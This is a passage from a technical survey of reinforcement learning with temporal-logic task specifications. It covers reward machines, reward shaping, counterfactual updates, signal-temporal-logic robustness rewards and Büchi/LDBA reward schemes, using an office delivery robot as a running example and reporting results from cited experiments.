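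Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the product is also optimal for the original task with its history-dependent reward. The policy takes the automaton's state as an input, so the designer has to run the automaton on the robot too.

### Reward machines

A reward machine combines the automaton and the reward in one object. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give the definition now in common use. For a set of propositions 𝒫, environment states S and actions A, a reward machine is a tuple (U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ), where

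- U is a finite set of states and u₀ is the starting state in U;
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U;
- δᵤ takes a state in U and a label, and returns the next state in U or F;
- δᵣ takes a state in U and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of environment state, action and next environment state.

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ takes a state and a label and returns a number. The parcel task fits this form, with U = {start, carrying}, u₀ = start and F = {done, failed}. The function δᵤ is the table above, and δᵣ returns 1 for each entry that leads to "done" and 0 for the rest. The full definition is useful when the reward also depends on details the propositions leave out, for example when each movement incurs a small penalty for the energy it uses.

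A reward machine with one state can express any reward that depends only on the current step. With more states, it can reward the same step differently after different histories, if a finite memory can tell those histories apart. For example, it can reward only the third delivery. Because reward machines have finitely many states, none can count without limit, so none can check that a robot has made exactly as many deliveries as pickups when there is no limit on the number of pickups.

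Designers can write a reward machine directly, and some methods learn one from data. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) constructs one from formulas. The designer lists pairs of a reward and a formula, for instance 1 for delivering the parcel and 0.2 for delivering the mail. The procedure turns each formula into an automaton, runs all of them side by side, and at each step gives the reward for every formula that the run so far satisfies. The resulting machine can have as many states as the product of the automata's sizes, so five automata with four states each can require 4⁵ = 1,024 states.

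Under this construction, once the robot has delivered the parcel, every longer version of the run also satisfies the formula, so the machine gives the reward again at every later step. With γ = 0.9, an endless series of these rewards has a discounted total ten times that of a single one and could outweigh the reward for the mail. To prevent this, the designer can end the episode at "done", give the reward only when a formula first becomes true, or change the formula. *LTL and Beyond* changes the formula in a coffee delivery task, adding a clause that requires the robot, once it has the coffee, to be at the office only at the final step.

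### What the reward guarantees

Alur and colleagues define a successful conversion as one where every policy that is optimal for the new objective is also optimal for the original one. This must hold for all transition probabilities, because the designer does not know them when choosing the reward.

Giving a reward of 1 on entering "done" and discounting it fails this test. Suppose the robot's short route from earlier, with a 5 per cent risk of skidding into the puddle, takes seven moves, and the detour, with a 1 per cent risk, takes nine. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.95 × 0.9⁶ = 0.505 and the detour 0.99 × 0.9⁸ = 0.426. The agent learns the short route, although the detour is more likely to satisfy the formula. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.894 and 0.914, and the agent takes the detour. But if the detour took five extra moves instead of two, the agent would choose the short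 route even with this higher γ.

A fixed horizon removes the problem. The designer sets a number of steps H, and the agent receives 1 after exactly H steps if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Every success is then rewarded at the same step, so discounting shrinks all the rewards by the same factor. The expected reward is that factor times the satisfaction probability, so the same policies maximise both. Jothimurugan and colleagues state this as a theorem for all finite-horizon specifications. They add that the learning guarantees for ordinary rewards carry over, including bounds on how much experience an agent needs to find a near-optimal policy.

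If "done" is permanent, as in the parcel task, the designer can instead give the reward on entry to "done" and use no discounting within the horizon. This is wrong for the stricter formula that adds "and G (not w)", because the robot could collect its reward at the desk and then drive through the puddle. For that formula, the designer has to withhold the reward until step H.

The guarantee is for success within H steps, so the best action can depend on the time left. With 20 steps left the robot should take the detour, but with seven only the short route can succeed. The agent's state must therefore include the time left as well as the automaton's state. The designer also has to choose H, and a run in which the robot would have arrived at step H + 1 counts as a failure.

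### Sparse rewards and shaping

A correct reward can still be very hard to learn from. Suppose an untrained robot, moving at random, finds the parcel in one episode out of 20, and then reaches the desk in one out of 20 of those episodes. Only one episode in 400 brings any reward, and the other 399 all give the agent the same reward of zero.

Even after a success, information travels slowly. Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in the product state (s, u). After each step it moves this estimate towards

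r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. If all estimates start at zero, the first successful run changes only the estimate for the last move before the desk. The next run along the same path changes the one before it, so the start of a seven-move path learns of the reward only on the seventh success.

Adding a bonus for the pickup as a remedy can change which policy is best. Suppose the robot can collect the parcel from either of two shelves. Shelf A is three moves from the start and four from the desk, while shelf B is one move from the start and seven from the desk. With the task reward alone, A is worth 0.531 and B is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.478. With a bonus of 0.5 at the pickup, A is worth 0.936 and B is worth 0.978, so the agent learns to use B, the slower route.

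Potential-based shaping gives the agent the same early signal without this side effect. The designer assigns a number Φ(u), the potential, to each automaton state, and adds to the reward for every move from u to u′ the term

γΦ(u′) − Φ(u).

In this example, the potentials are 0 for start, 0.5 for carrying and 0 for done. The added terms on the seven-move run via shelf A, with γ = 0.9, are as follows.

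| Move | Automaton | Shaping term | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | stays in start | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | start to carrying | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.3645 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | stays in carrying | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 each | −0.0988 in total |
| 7 | carrying to done | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.2657 |

The discounted terms sum to 0.3645 − 0.0988 − 0.2657 = 0. The agent gets 0.45 when it picks up the parcel, then loses the same discounted amount while it carries the parcel and when it delivers it. The run is still worth 0.531, and the run by way of shelf B still 0.478.

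This works for any run, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once at the same discount. After T moves, only γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. The first state is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change as long as the final term is zero. Toro Icarte and colleagues take the general theorem from Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who proved it in 1999.

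The final term is zero only if every ending has potential 0, including "failed". Giving "failed" a potential of −1 would add a lasting penalty for failure and could change the best policy. If a time limit stops the episode while the robot is still carrying the parcel, the program should treat the potential at that point as 0 too.

The potentials can also come from the reward machine itself. *LTL and Beyond* treats the machine as a small decision problem where the agent can choose any label, computes the value of each state, and uses the negative of that value as the potential. The coffee task has the same four stages as the parcel task, but with breakable decorations in place of the wet floor. Its potentials are −0.9 before the coffee, −1 with the coffee and 0 at either ending. The agent then earns 0.09 for each step without the coffee and 0.1 for each step with it. If it breaks a decoration,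 it immediately earns 0.9 without the coffee or 1.0 with it.

The discounted shaping terms add up to 0.9 on every run, so they give no advantage to a policy that breaks decorations. A robot that breaks one on its first move collects the 0.9 immediately, while one that wanders forever without the coffee collects 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 in small amounts. However, the theorem applies only to the optimal policy, and a half-trained agent may well act on the large immediate reward before it has learned what the small ones add up to.

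In experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, shaping with these potentials sped up learning in grid worlds for the methods that work directly on the product, but did not help in environments with continuous states. Any potential that depends only on the automaton's state changes when the robot picks up the parcel, but does not change as the robot approaches it.

### Counterfactual updates

Unlike shaping, which changes the reward, counterfactual updates let the robot learn more from each step. Suppose the robot drives over the desk without the parcel. In ordinary Q-learning, it would learn only that this move earns no reward in the state "start". But the program has the whole reward machine, so it can also compute that the same move in the state "carrying" would have completed the task and earned a reward of 1.

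The method, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), does this after every step. When the agent moves from s to s′ by action a, the program goes through every non-terminal state u of the machine, looks up the reward and next state the machine would have given from u, and updates the estimate for (s, u, a). One real step thus trains the agent for every stage of the task. In the example above, the robot no longer has to wait for the one episode in 400 in which it completes both legs. It learns about the second leg from every chance visit to the desk, so it already knows part of the way when it finds the parcel.

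Like Q-learning, CRM with a table of estimates converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof relies on the environment's next state depending only on s and a. The automaton records the run but does not influence the environment, so an imagined transition has the same probability as a real one.

This assumption can fail on a physical robot. If a heavy parcel makes the robot skid, moves made with an empty tray give the wrong probabilities for moves made with a full one. Adding the tray's weight to the environment state restores the guarantee, but then the robot learns nothing about driving with a full tray from steps made with an empty one, and most of the benefit disappears. The method also needs an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions its current policy would not choose.

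### The experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues first tested this kind of sharing with progression, before they developed reward machines. Their algorithm, LPOPL, kept a separate neural network for each remaining formula and updated all of them after every step. They tested it on ten tasks in the Minecraft grid world, such as making a bed from wood and grass. Five of the maps were random, and they chose the other five from 1,000 because shortsighted solutions did especially badly on them. They ran each method three times per map, for 100,000 steps each time. LPOPL found optimal policies. The hierarchical methods, which train one policy to reach each event and then chain the policies together, converged to worse ones because the quickest way to get wood may end far from the workbench. When the researchers removed unnecessary ordering from the formulas, the best achievable reward rose by 8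 per cent.

The 2018 experiments with reward machines compared a similar algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), with ordinary Q-learning on the product and with two hierarchical methods. QRM keeps separate estimates for each state of the machine, and with tables instead of neural networks it makes exactly the same updates as CRM. Toro Icarte and colleagues used three environments:

- an office grid with four tasks, such as bringing coffee without breaking decorations, with 30 runs of 50,000 steps;
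- the ten Minecraft tasks on ten random maps, with three runs of a million steps on each;
- a "water world" of moving coloured balls that the agent must touch in a given order, with ten tasks, ten maps and two million steps.

In the office, QRM quickly learned optimal policies for all four tasks. The hierarchical methods again settled on worse policies, and ordinary Q-learning had not found an optimal one by the end of the runs. QRM also did best in the other two environments, although in the water world it used neural networks and had no guarantee of convergence.

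These agents all learned several tasks at once, which favours methods that share experience between tasks. The 2020 study added single-task runs. CRM still beat ordinary Q-learning on the hardest office task, over 60 runs, but by a smaller margin. The gap was much larger in Minecraft, where rewards are rarer.

The most informative results come from a simulated six-jointed robot, loosely modelled on a cheetah. One task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that, over 20 runs, CRM averaged about nine laps and HRM, a hierarchical method that trains a policy for each transition of the reward machine, averaged about six. HRM ran at full speed into each turning point and overshot, while CRM learned to brake. The standard algorithm on the product was no better than random even after 30 million steps, which took more than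 three days.

In the other task, the robot had to run past a series of markers to a distant goal, and it earned a reward only for reaching the goal. HRM did best, reaching the goal in under 90 steps. CRM reached it in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. Imagining a different stage of the task helps only if the robot sometimes does what that stage requires by accident, and a robot that can barely run never reaches the last marker by accident. The parcel task is more like running back and forth, because a wandering robot will sometimes cross the desk.

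The extra updates also cost computing time. The table gives average training times when the agent learned all the tasks of an environment together.

| Environment | Standard algorithm on the product | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |

This trade-off is worthwhile for a physical robot, where each step takes far more resources than a calculation. The advantage is smaller in a fast simulator, but the standard algorithm can still fail when given more time, as it did in the three-day run. All of these experiments assumed correct labels, an assumption that Toro Icarte and colleagues themselves call unrealistic for many real problems.

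QRM and HRM have since become standard baselines. Jothimurugan and colleagues compare both with DiRL, which trains a policy for each leg of a task and searches for the best sequence of legs. They test the methods in a simulated warehouse, where a robot must visit up to four regions in order and avoid obstacles. DiRL handles long specifications well and beat earlier methods on a pick-and-place task with a robot arm, but unlike tabular QRM, it does not guarantee an optimal policy.

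## Rewards that measure how nearly a formula is satisfied

With an automaton reward, a robot that stops just short of the desk gets 0, the same as one that never leaves its charger, because both runs violate the formula. A second family of methods replaces true and false with a number called robustness and uses it as the reward. Robustness is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin of satisfaction or violation.

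### From truth values to margins

Robustness needs propositions that compare a measured quantity with a threshold, such as x < 1, where x is the robot's distance to the desk in metres. Signal temporal logic (STL) builds its formulas from such comparisons and puts a time window on each temporal operator. For example, F[0,60] (x < 1) means that the robot comes within a metre of the desk in the next 60 seconds.

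Li and colleagues, who used the mess-making robot to argue for logic, considered compulsory time windows a poor fit for robotics. A designer who wanted a robot to put a beer in the fridge would have to decide how long each step may take, and a limit too short for the hardware would make a feasible task impossible. Their alternative, truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), makes the windows optional and works on finite runs of any length.

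The two logics define robustness by the same rules, except that STL has no X operator. Below, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ from step t onward, and f(s) is any quantity computable from the state.

| Formula | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|
| f(s) < c | c − f(sₜ) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| X φ | ρ(φ, t + 1) |
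| G φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all steps t′ from t on |
| F φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over all steps t′ from t on |
| φ U ψ | for each step t′ from t on, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) over the steps from t until just before t′; the robustness is the maximum of these values |

If an operator has a time window, the minimum or maximum covers only the steps in that window.

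Suppose the office robot must come within 1 metre of the desk at some point and always stay more than 0.5 metres from the wet floor. If x is its distance to the desk and y its distance to the wet floor, the formula is F (x < 1) and G (y > 0.5). On one run, the robot comes as close as 0.4 metres to the desk and 0.7 metres to the wet floor. The first part of the formula scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, the second scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the whole run scores min(0.6, 0.2) = 0.2. If every position on this run shifted by less than 0.2 metres, the run would still satisfy the formula.

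Failed runs get different scores too. A robot that keeps the same distance from the wet floor but stops 3 metres from the desk scores −2, and one that stops 1.5 metres away scores −0.5. The agent can therefore learn that the second run was better before it has ever reached the desk.

### What the minimum hides

If the robot in the first run had driven to 0.1 metres from the desk instead of 0.4, the score would still have been 0.2. Only staying farther from the wet floor would have raised it. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because the agent always works on the requirement that limits its score. The drawback is that progress on any other requirement does not raise the score. A robot that has once come within 0.2 metres of the wet floor scores −0.3 whether it then stops 1.2 metres from the desk or right beside it.

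G and F discard information in the same way. The score for G depends only on the worst step, so brushing past the wet floor once gets the same score as driving along its edge for an hour.

The minimum also compares quantities that may have different units. If one part of a formula is measured in metres and another is a gripper opening measured from 0 to 100, the agent may work on one and neglect the other. Li and colleagues rescaled their quantities by hand to prevent this. Rescaling means choosing weights, much as a designer does when writing a reward by hand. Some propositions, such as "someone has pressed the call button", have no natural margin.

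### Smoothed versions

A common remedy is to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation that responds to every term:

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ)).

The approximation for the maximum is the same without the minus signs. β sets how closely each approximation follows the exact value, and the error is at most (log n)/β. With β = 5, the smoothed minimum of 0.6 and 0.2 is 0.175. If the agent drives to 0.1 metres from the desk, the smoothed minimum rises to 0.194, so the agent gets some credit for the improvement. With β = 50, both values round to 0.200, so the agent gets almost no credit.

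But a small β makes the sign of the score unreliable. Suppose the robot parks 1.5 metres from the desk for 200 steps, so x < 1 has robustness −0.5 at every step. The exact score for F (x < 1) is −0.5. The smoothed maximum with β = 5 is −0.5 + (log 200)/5 = 0.56, which would count as a success. With β = 50 it is −0.39.

Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used smoothing because it gives the score a gradient, the direction of change to a run that raises the score fastest. Their method, temporal logic policy search, collects 40 runs, moves each recorded path a short way along the gradient, and shifts the policy towards the runs that most resemble the improved paths. They tested it on a simulated car that had to reach a goal past an obstacle, and on a harder task with three goals in a fixed order. An existing method that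 used the exact robustness did about as well on the first task, but on the second it learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy. Larger values of β gave better results up to a point, and a small β could make training diverge.

Smoothing also helps with a mismatch between robustness and standard RL algorithms. Q-learning adds up rewards step by step, whereas the score for F is a maximum over the whole run. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) replaces the maximum with the smoothed version and drops the logarithm. This leaves a sum of per-step rewards e^(βr), where r is the robustness of the inner formula at that step. The agent's state also holds its last few positions to supply the necessary memory. The number of states therefore grows quickly, and a grid of 16 squares with a memory of three steps already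 had 676.

Dropping the logarithm can change which policy is best, but only if something is random. With β = 50, the value used in the experiments, and a task in which only one step counts, a policy that always scores 0.2 earns e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A policy that scores 0.5 on one run in a hundred and −1 on the rest earns about 720 million on average, although it nearly always fails. For G the reward is −e^(−βr), which instead gives most weight to the rare worst runs.

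### Early results on robot arms

Li and colleagues first tested TLTL rewards in 2016 on a simulated arm with three joints. In one task the arm had to reach a goal and stay there without touching two obstacles, and in the other it had to visit three goals in order among three obstacles. They compared the robustness reward with two hand-written ones. The first gave fixed amounts, such as 5 at the goal and −2 inside an obstacle. The second was a weighted sum of distances, with weights chosen by a systematic search.

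On the first task, the tuned distance reward did about as well as the robustness reward. On the second, the robustness reward did clearly better, and the fixed rewards were too rare for the arm to learn anything useful. The results are averages over four training runs per reward, and the paper gives them only as curves. It also scores every agent by robustness, which favours the agents trained on it.

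The test on a physical robot does not have that problem, because the researchers counted successes. A Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required the arm never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot, to keep the gripper closed until then, and to keep it open afterwards. Training took about 80 minutes of movement, in 80 rounds of ten attempts lasting about six seconds each. The researchers removed the toaster for training and let the arm pass through the space it had occupied, with a penalty that grew with depth. In simulation, they had found that this helped learning more than ending the attempt at the first contact. The trained policy succeeded in all ten trials. With a hand-written reward with manually tuned weights, the robot never learned when to open the gripper. This shows that robustness can train a real arm, but a single baseline on a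 single task is little evidence of how it compares with a better hand-written reward.

### Graded monitors and reward machines

In these experiments the robustness reward came only at the end of the run. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) provides one at every step. Each proposition has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. For a pole balanced on a cart, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as it tilts to 12 degrees. A program called a reward monitor stores the running minimum or maximum for each part of the formula and, after every step, outputs the formula's current value as the reward. If the agent breaks a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed penalty or no reward for the rest of the episode.

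The monitor's size grows only in proportion to the formula's size, whereas a deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in it. The monitor is smaller partly because it keeps some of the information in stored numbers. The paper's definition of the agent's state leaves out those numbers, so two histories with different future rewards can look identical to the agent.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors with true-or-false ones in 12 standard environments. They judged both by a separate measure of task completion, which was hidden from the agent and averaged over all of training. The graded monitor did better in 11 of 12 environments. The difference was largest for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing up to a given height, where the graded monitor reached 95 per cent and the true-or-false one 5 per cent. In several grid worlds the difference was under two percentage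 points. On Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses ice with holes in it, the true-or-false monitor did better, with 62 per cent against 59. Straight-line progress is a poor guide on such grids because it ignores obstacles.

The rewards that came with the environments still beat the graded monitors in nine of the 12 cases, although some of those rewards use information the monitors did not have. For the cart and pole, the completion measure is the average of the two graded propositions in the formula, which gives the graded monitor an advantage.

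*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses a reward machine that changes state when the robustness of a short STL formula crosses a threshold. In one test, the agent had to pick up a key and open a door. On a 12 by 12 grid, five agents trained this way opened the door in 27 steps on average, while five trained on the environment's own reward averaged 926 steps, mostly because they ran out of time. On a 7 by 7 grid there was no real difference. The formulas in this task only check whether the agent has the key and has opened the door, so the reward machine probably contributed more to the improvement than STL did.

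Gómez Ruiz and colleagues made better use of the logic in another test, in which a cart had to keep a pole upright, visit region A on its left and then stay in region B on its right. The cart earned 2 points per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B, and some agents kept collecting the 2 points instead of moving on to B. The researchers added the formula F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0), where x is now the cart's position, to describe a cart that stays on the left for 300 steps in a row. They ended the episode whenever the formula became true. Some of the ten agents trained without the formula stayed at about 800 points, while all ten reached about 3,000 with it.

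### A high average score can mean more failures

An agent trained on robustness maximises the expected score, not the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose the robot can reach the desk through a narrow gap or a wide aisle, and on both routes stops so close to the desk that only its distance from the wet floor determines the score. In the gap it always passes 0.6 metres from the wet floor and scores 0.1. In the aisle it usually keeps 1.1 metres away and scores 0.6, but in 40 per cent of runs, people crossing the aisle force it to within 0.3 metres, and it scores −0.2. The expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 for the aisle and 0.1 for the gap. The agent therefore learns to take the aisle and violates the formula in 40 per cent of runs, although it would never violate it in the gap.

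Capping the score at 0.1 would reverse this choice because the aisle would then average −0.02. But the agent would still trade the size of its failures against their number.

In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) offer a proof that the two goals coincide for formulas of the form F φ. The proof assumes that robustness tends to be higher in states that are fewer steps from satisfying φ, or deeper inside the region that satisfies it. It is not conclusive, because it varies the satisfaction probability while holding fixed how deep the successful runs go. This excludes the trade-off that causes the problem, between succeeding often and succeeding by a wide margin.

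Their practical argument is stronger. Training is finite, and an agent that gets partial credit may find a good policy long before one that has to succeed by chance. In their second experiment, a simulated robot had to visit a blue and a green region every four time units. After 1,200 episodes, the policy trained on robustness satisfied the formula in every test run, while the policy trained on satisfaction probability never did. Aksaray and colleagues found a smaller gap on a similar task after 2,000 episodes, with 94 per cent for robustness and 73 per cent for probability. In both studies, either kind of training succeeded almost every time on simple tasks of reaching a region. With unlimited training, the agent that maximises probability would do at least as well. Neither study gave that agent any help such as reward shaping, which might have narrowed the gap.

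Jones and colleagues also point out that robustness still gives guidance when no policy can satisfy the formula, but whether that guidance is useful depends on the task. The robot that must stay dry until it has the mop cannot succeed if the mop stands in the puddle, 2 metres from the edge, and the robot can grab it only from within 0.5 metres. When the robot is z metres into the puddle, it misses the requirement to stay dry by z and the requirement to reach the mop by 1.5 − z. The best score comes where the two are equal, so the robot drives 0.75 metres into the puddle and stops there, wet and still too far away to grab the mop.

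Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, accept the objection and maximise the satisfaction probability instead. They translate the formula into an automaton with timers. Whenever a deadline starts to run, such as "return to the centre within 30 steps", the automaton adds a timer to a list that forms part of the agent's state. They account for margins by treating the robot's position as if it were measured with noise, so a robot well inside a region counts as certainly inside, and one on the boundary counts as inside with probability 0.5. The paper proves that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. However, that return requires full reward at every step, so a policy can only approach it if the robot must first travel to where the reward is earned.

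They tested the method on a cart with a pole and four simulated robot arms and hands, with five training runs each. The agents had to reach a region on one side and then one on the other without leaving a safe range. In a harder version, they also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The baselines trained on robustness, and either received the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements or used a neural network with memory. On the easier version, the new method quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the baselines everywhere except on one arm, where the baselines were competitive. On the harder version, the baselines did much worse, while the new method stayed at or near the best possible rate.

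Bozkurt and colleagues also ran their method without the imaginary noise, so that the machine used only true and false. Satisfaction rates hardly changed, but the margins were generally smaller. So on these tasks the agents succeeded because the machine tracked stages and deadlines, and the numerical information mainly increased the margins. The list of timers has a fixed length, 50 in the experiments. A formula that starts many deadlines at once could exceed it, and the machine treats any obligation that does not fit as failed.

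### When to use robustness

Robustness is a good choice when the task concerns continuous quantities, the margin itself matters, and the agent would almost never succeed by chance. Swinging up a pendulum and keeping an arm clear of a toaster are examples. The designer must be able to put the quantities on a common scale, and should check both the trained agent's average score and how often it satisfies the formula.

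An automaton reward is better when the task consists of discrete events or has many stages, or when the satisfaction probability matters most. The parcel task is one such task, but the robot could still benefit from guidance on the way to the parcel. The designer can provide it through potential-based shaping, with a potential that depends on both the automaton's state and the distance to the next target. The robot then receives some reward for each metre of progress.

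## Tasks without an end, and what training can guarantee

The parcel task ends at the desk, where an automaton can confirm the delivery, but a patrol has no final step. Suppose the office robot must keep returning to both the desk and its charger for as long as it runs. With b for "the robot is at its charger", the formula is (G F d) and (G F b). No finite run can show whether the robot satisfies this formula, because it could still stop for good after a thousand rounds or start its rounds after a thousand idle hours. The automaton therefore has no "done" state, and the robot would never receive a reward for completing the task.

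### Automata for endless traces

A Büchi automaton has accepting transitions instead of accepting end states. It accepts an endless trace if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often while reading the trace. The automaton for the patrol needs two states.

| Current state | Label | Next state | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| desk next | d | charger next | no |
| desk next | no d | desk next | no |
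| charger next | b | desk next | yes |
| charger next | no b | charger next | no |

Each accepting transition completes a round, so endless rounds and endless accepting transitions are the same thing.

This automaton is deterministic, but some formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton. One is F G d, which requires that from some point on the robot never leaves the desk. Suppose it had one. Whatever has happened so far, a robot that now stays at the desk forever satisfies the formula, so the automaton must take an accepting transition after some finite wait. If the robot then leaves for one step, comes back, waits for the next accepting transition and repeats this forever, the automaton accepts the trace even though it violates the formula.

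Rabin automata stay deterministic but use a more complicated test. Each automaton has one or more pairs of transition sets (B, G). It accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, the transitions in B eventually stop occurring while some transition in G keeps recurring. F G d needs only one pair, where B contains the transitions away from the desk and G contains those at the desk.

In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues turned such pairs into rewards for model-free learning, in which the agent improves its policy without first estimating the transition probabilities. They gave each pair its own reward function, with a penalty for transitions in B and a reward for those in G. Hahn, Perez and colleagues found a flaw in this method in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In their example, an agent starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid. It may settle in either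 neighbouring cell but must never enter the opposite corner. It can rest or move at random to one of the two adjacent cells.

The right policy is to move once and then rest, which always satisfies the formula. But each of the two good cells belongs to a different Rabin pair, and an agent trained on one pair's rewards gains nothing by staying in the other pair's cell. If it lands there, it moves on and is equally likely to return to the start or enter the forbidden corner. It therefore satisfies the formula with probability 2/3.

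Hahn and colleagues therefore used a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), which keeps the single set of accepting transitions and allows limited choice. Its states form an initial part and a final part, and no transition leads from the final part back to the initial one. All accepting transitions lie in the final part, where each label leads to at most one next state, so any choice comes before the automaton enters it.

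An LDBA for F G d starts in a state "roaming" and can stay there whatever the label is. At any step it may jump to "settled", where every label with d gives an accepting transition and any other label leads to "failed". In the product MDP, the jump becomes an extra action, and taking it commits the agent to staying at the desk. In the grid example there is one jump for each good cell, and the agent can choose between them after seeing where it landed.

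With the LDBAs that Hahn and colleagues use, the best policy for the product achieves the highest satisfaction probability possible in the original environment. Büchi automata with unrestricted choice do not guarantee this, because the right choice may depend on future events that the agent cannot foresee.

The agent has to learn when to jump, and random exploration is a poor way to learn this. If an untrained robot jumps with probability 0.1 at each step and the desk is 50 steps away, it jumps too early in 99.5 per cent of attempts and ends up in "failed". The program can use the automaton to guide exploration by offering the jump only when the robot is at the desk. This loses nothing, because a jump anywhere else is useless. The program can also apply the counterfactual updates described for reward machines, so that every step the robot spends at the desk trains the estimates for "settled",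 whether or not the robot has jumped.

### Reward schemes for endless tasks

The simplest reward is a fixed amount for every accepting transition, with ordinary discounting. Alur and colleagues attribute this scheme to Hasanbeig and colleagues, who combined it with LDBAs. Alur and colleagues also point out that it can favour the wrong policy when the discount factor is below 1.

Rewarding each accepting transition can favor a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula, as a comparison that Hahn and colleagues make in passing shows. A steady policy is certain to produce an accepting transition every ten steps, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1. With probability 0.5, a risky policy produces one at every step; otherwise it never produces any, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0.5. With a reward of 1 per accepting transition and γ = 0.99, the steady policy earns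 about 9.6 and the risky one 50. The risky policy earns more than five times as much whatever the discount factor. The scheme selects the right policy only when the one most likely to succeed also collects accepting transitions quickly enough.

Hahn and colleagues proposed a different reward. They add an absorbing state, the sink, to the product. At every accepting transition the agent moves to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise continues as before. The agent maximises its probability of reaching the sink. The probability of having reached it after k accepting transitions is 1 − ζᵏ, so a run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1, however far apart those transitions are.

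The scheme still gives some credit to runs that produce accepting transitions for a while and then stop. With 20 such transitions, the probability of reaching the sink is 0.88 for ζ = 0.9, 0.18 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 for ζ = 0.9999. Hahn and colleagues prove that the best policy for reaching the sink also maximises the satisfaction probability once ζ is close enough to 1. By their proof, if no policy produces more than 20 accepting transitions on average before settling into its final pattern, and the second-best policy is 0.05 less likely to succeed than the best, then any ζ above 1 − 0.05/20 = 0.9975 is close enough. A designer rarely knows either the number of transitions or the gap between the policies, because both depend on the transition probabilities. If some policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 is correct in theory.

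In practice even that case needs a high ζ. Hahn and colleagues tested a model with a single decision between two chains of states. One chain is full of accepting transitions but ends in failure, while the other has none but ends in success. They trained with Q-learning for 20,000 episodes at each value of ζ. At low values, the learner estimated the same value for both chains, and the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. The estimate for the failing chain fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

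A high ζ makes rewards rare, because at 0.9999 the agent reaches the sink on average only once in 10,000 accepting transitions. Eventual discounting, which Voloshin and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives a reward at every accepting transition instead. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) describes it as discounting only the positive rewards, so steps without reward don't reduce the value of later rewards. With rewards of 1, k accepting transitions earn 1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). This is the probability of reaching the sink when ζ = γ, multiplied by a constant, so both schemes rank policies identically and need the same threshold. Alur and colleagues describe a 2020 scheme by Hahn's group that also leaves unrewarded steps undiscounted.

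Alper Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) used two discount factors, both below 1. In Alur and colleagues' account, an accepting state earns 1 − γ₁ and has the discount factor γ₁, while every other state earns 0 and has a larger factor γ₂. The guarantee again requires factors close enough to 1, and how close depends on the transition probabilities. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.99999, the steady policy is worth 0.99 and the risky one 0.5. Lowering γ₂ to 0.995 reduces the steady policy's value to 0.18, so γ₂ has to be much closer to 1 than γ₁ is.

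| Scheme | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per accepting transition, γ = 0.99 | 9.6 | 50 |
| Same reward, averaged per step | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sink, any ζ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Eventual discounting, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 50 |
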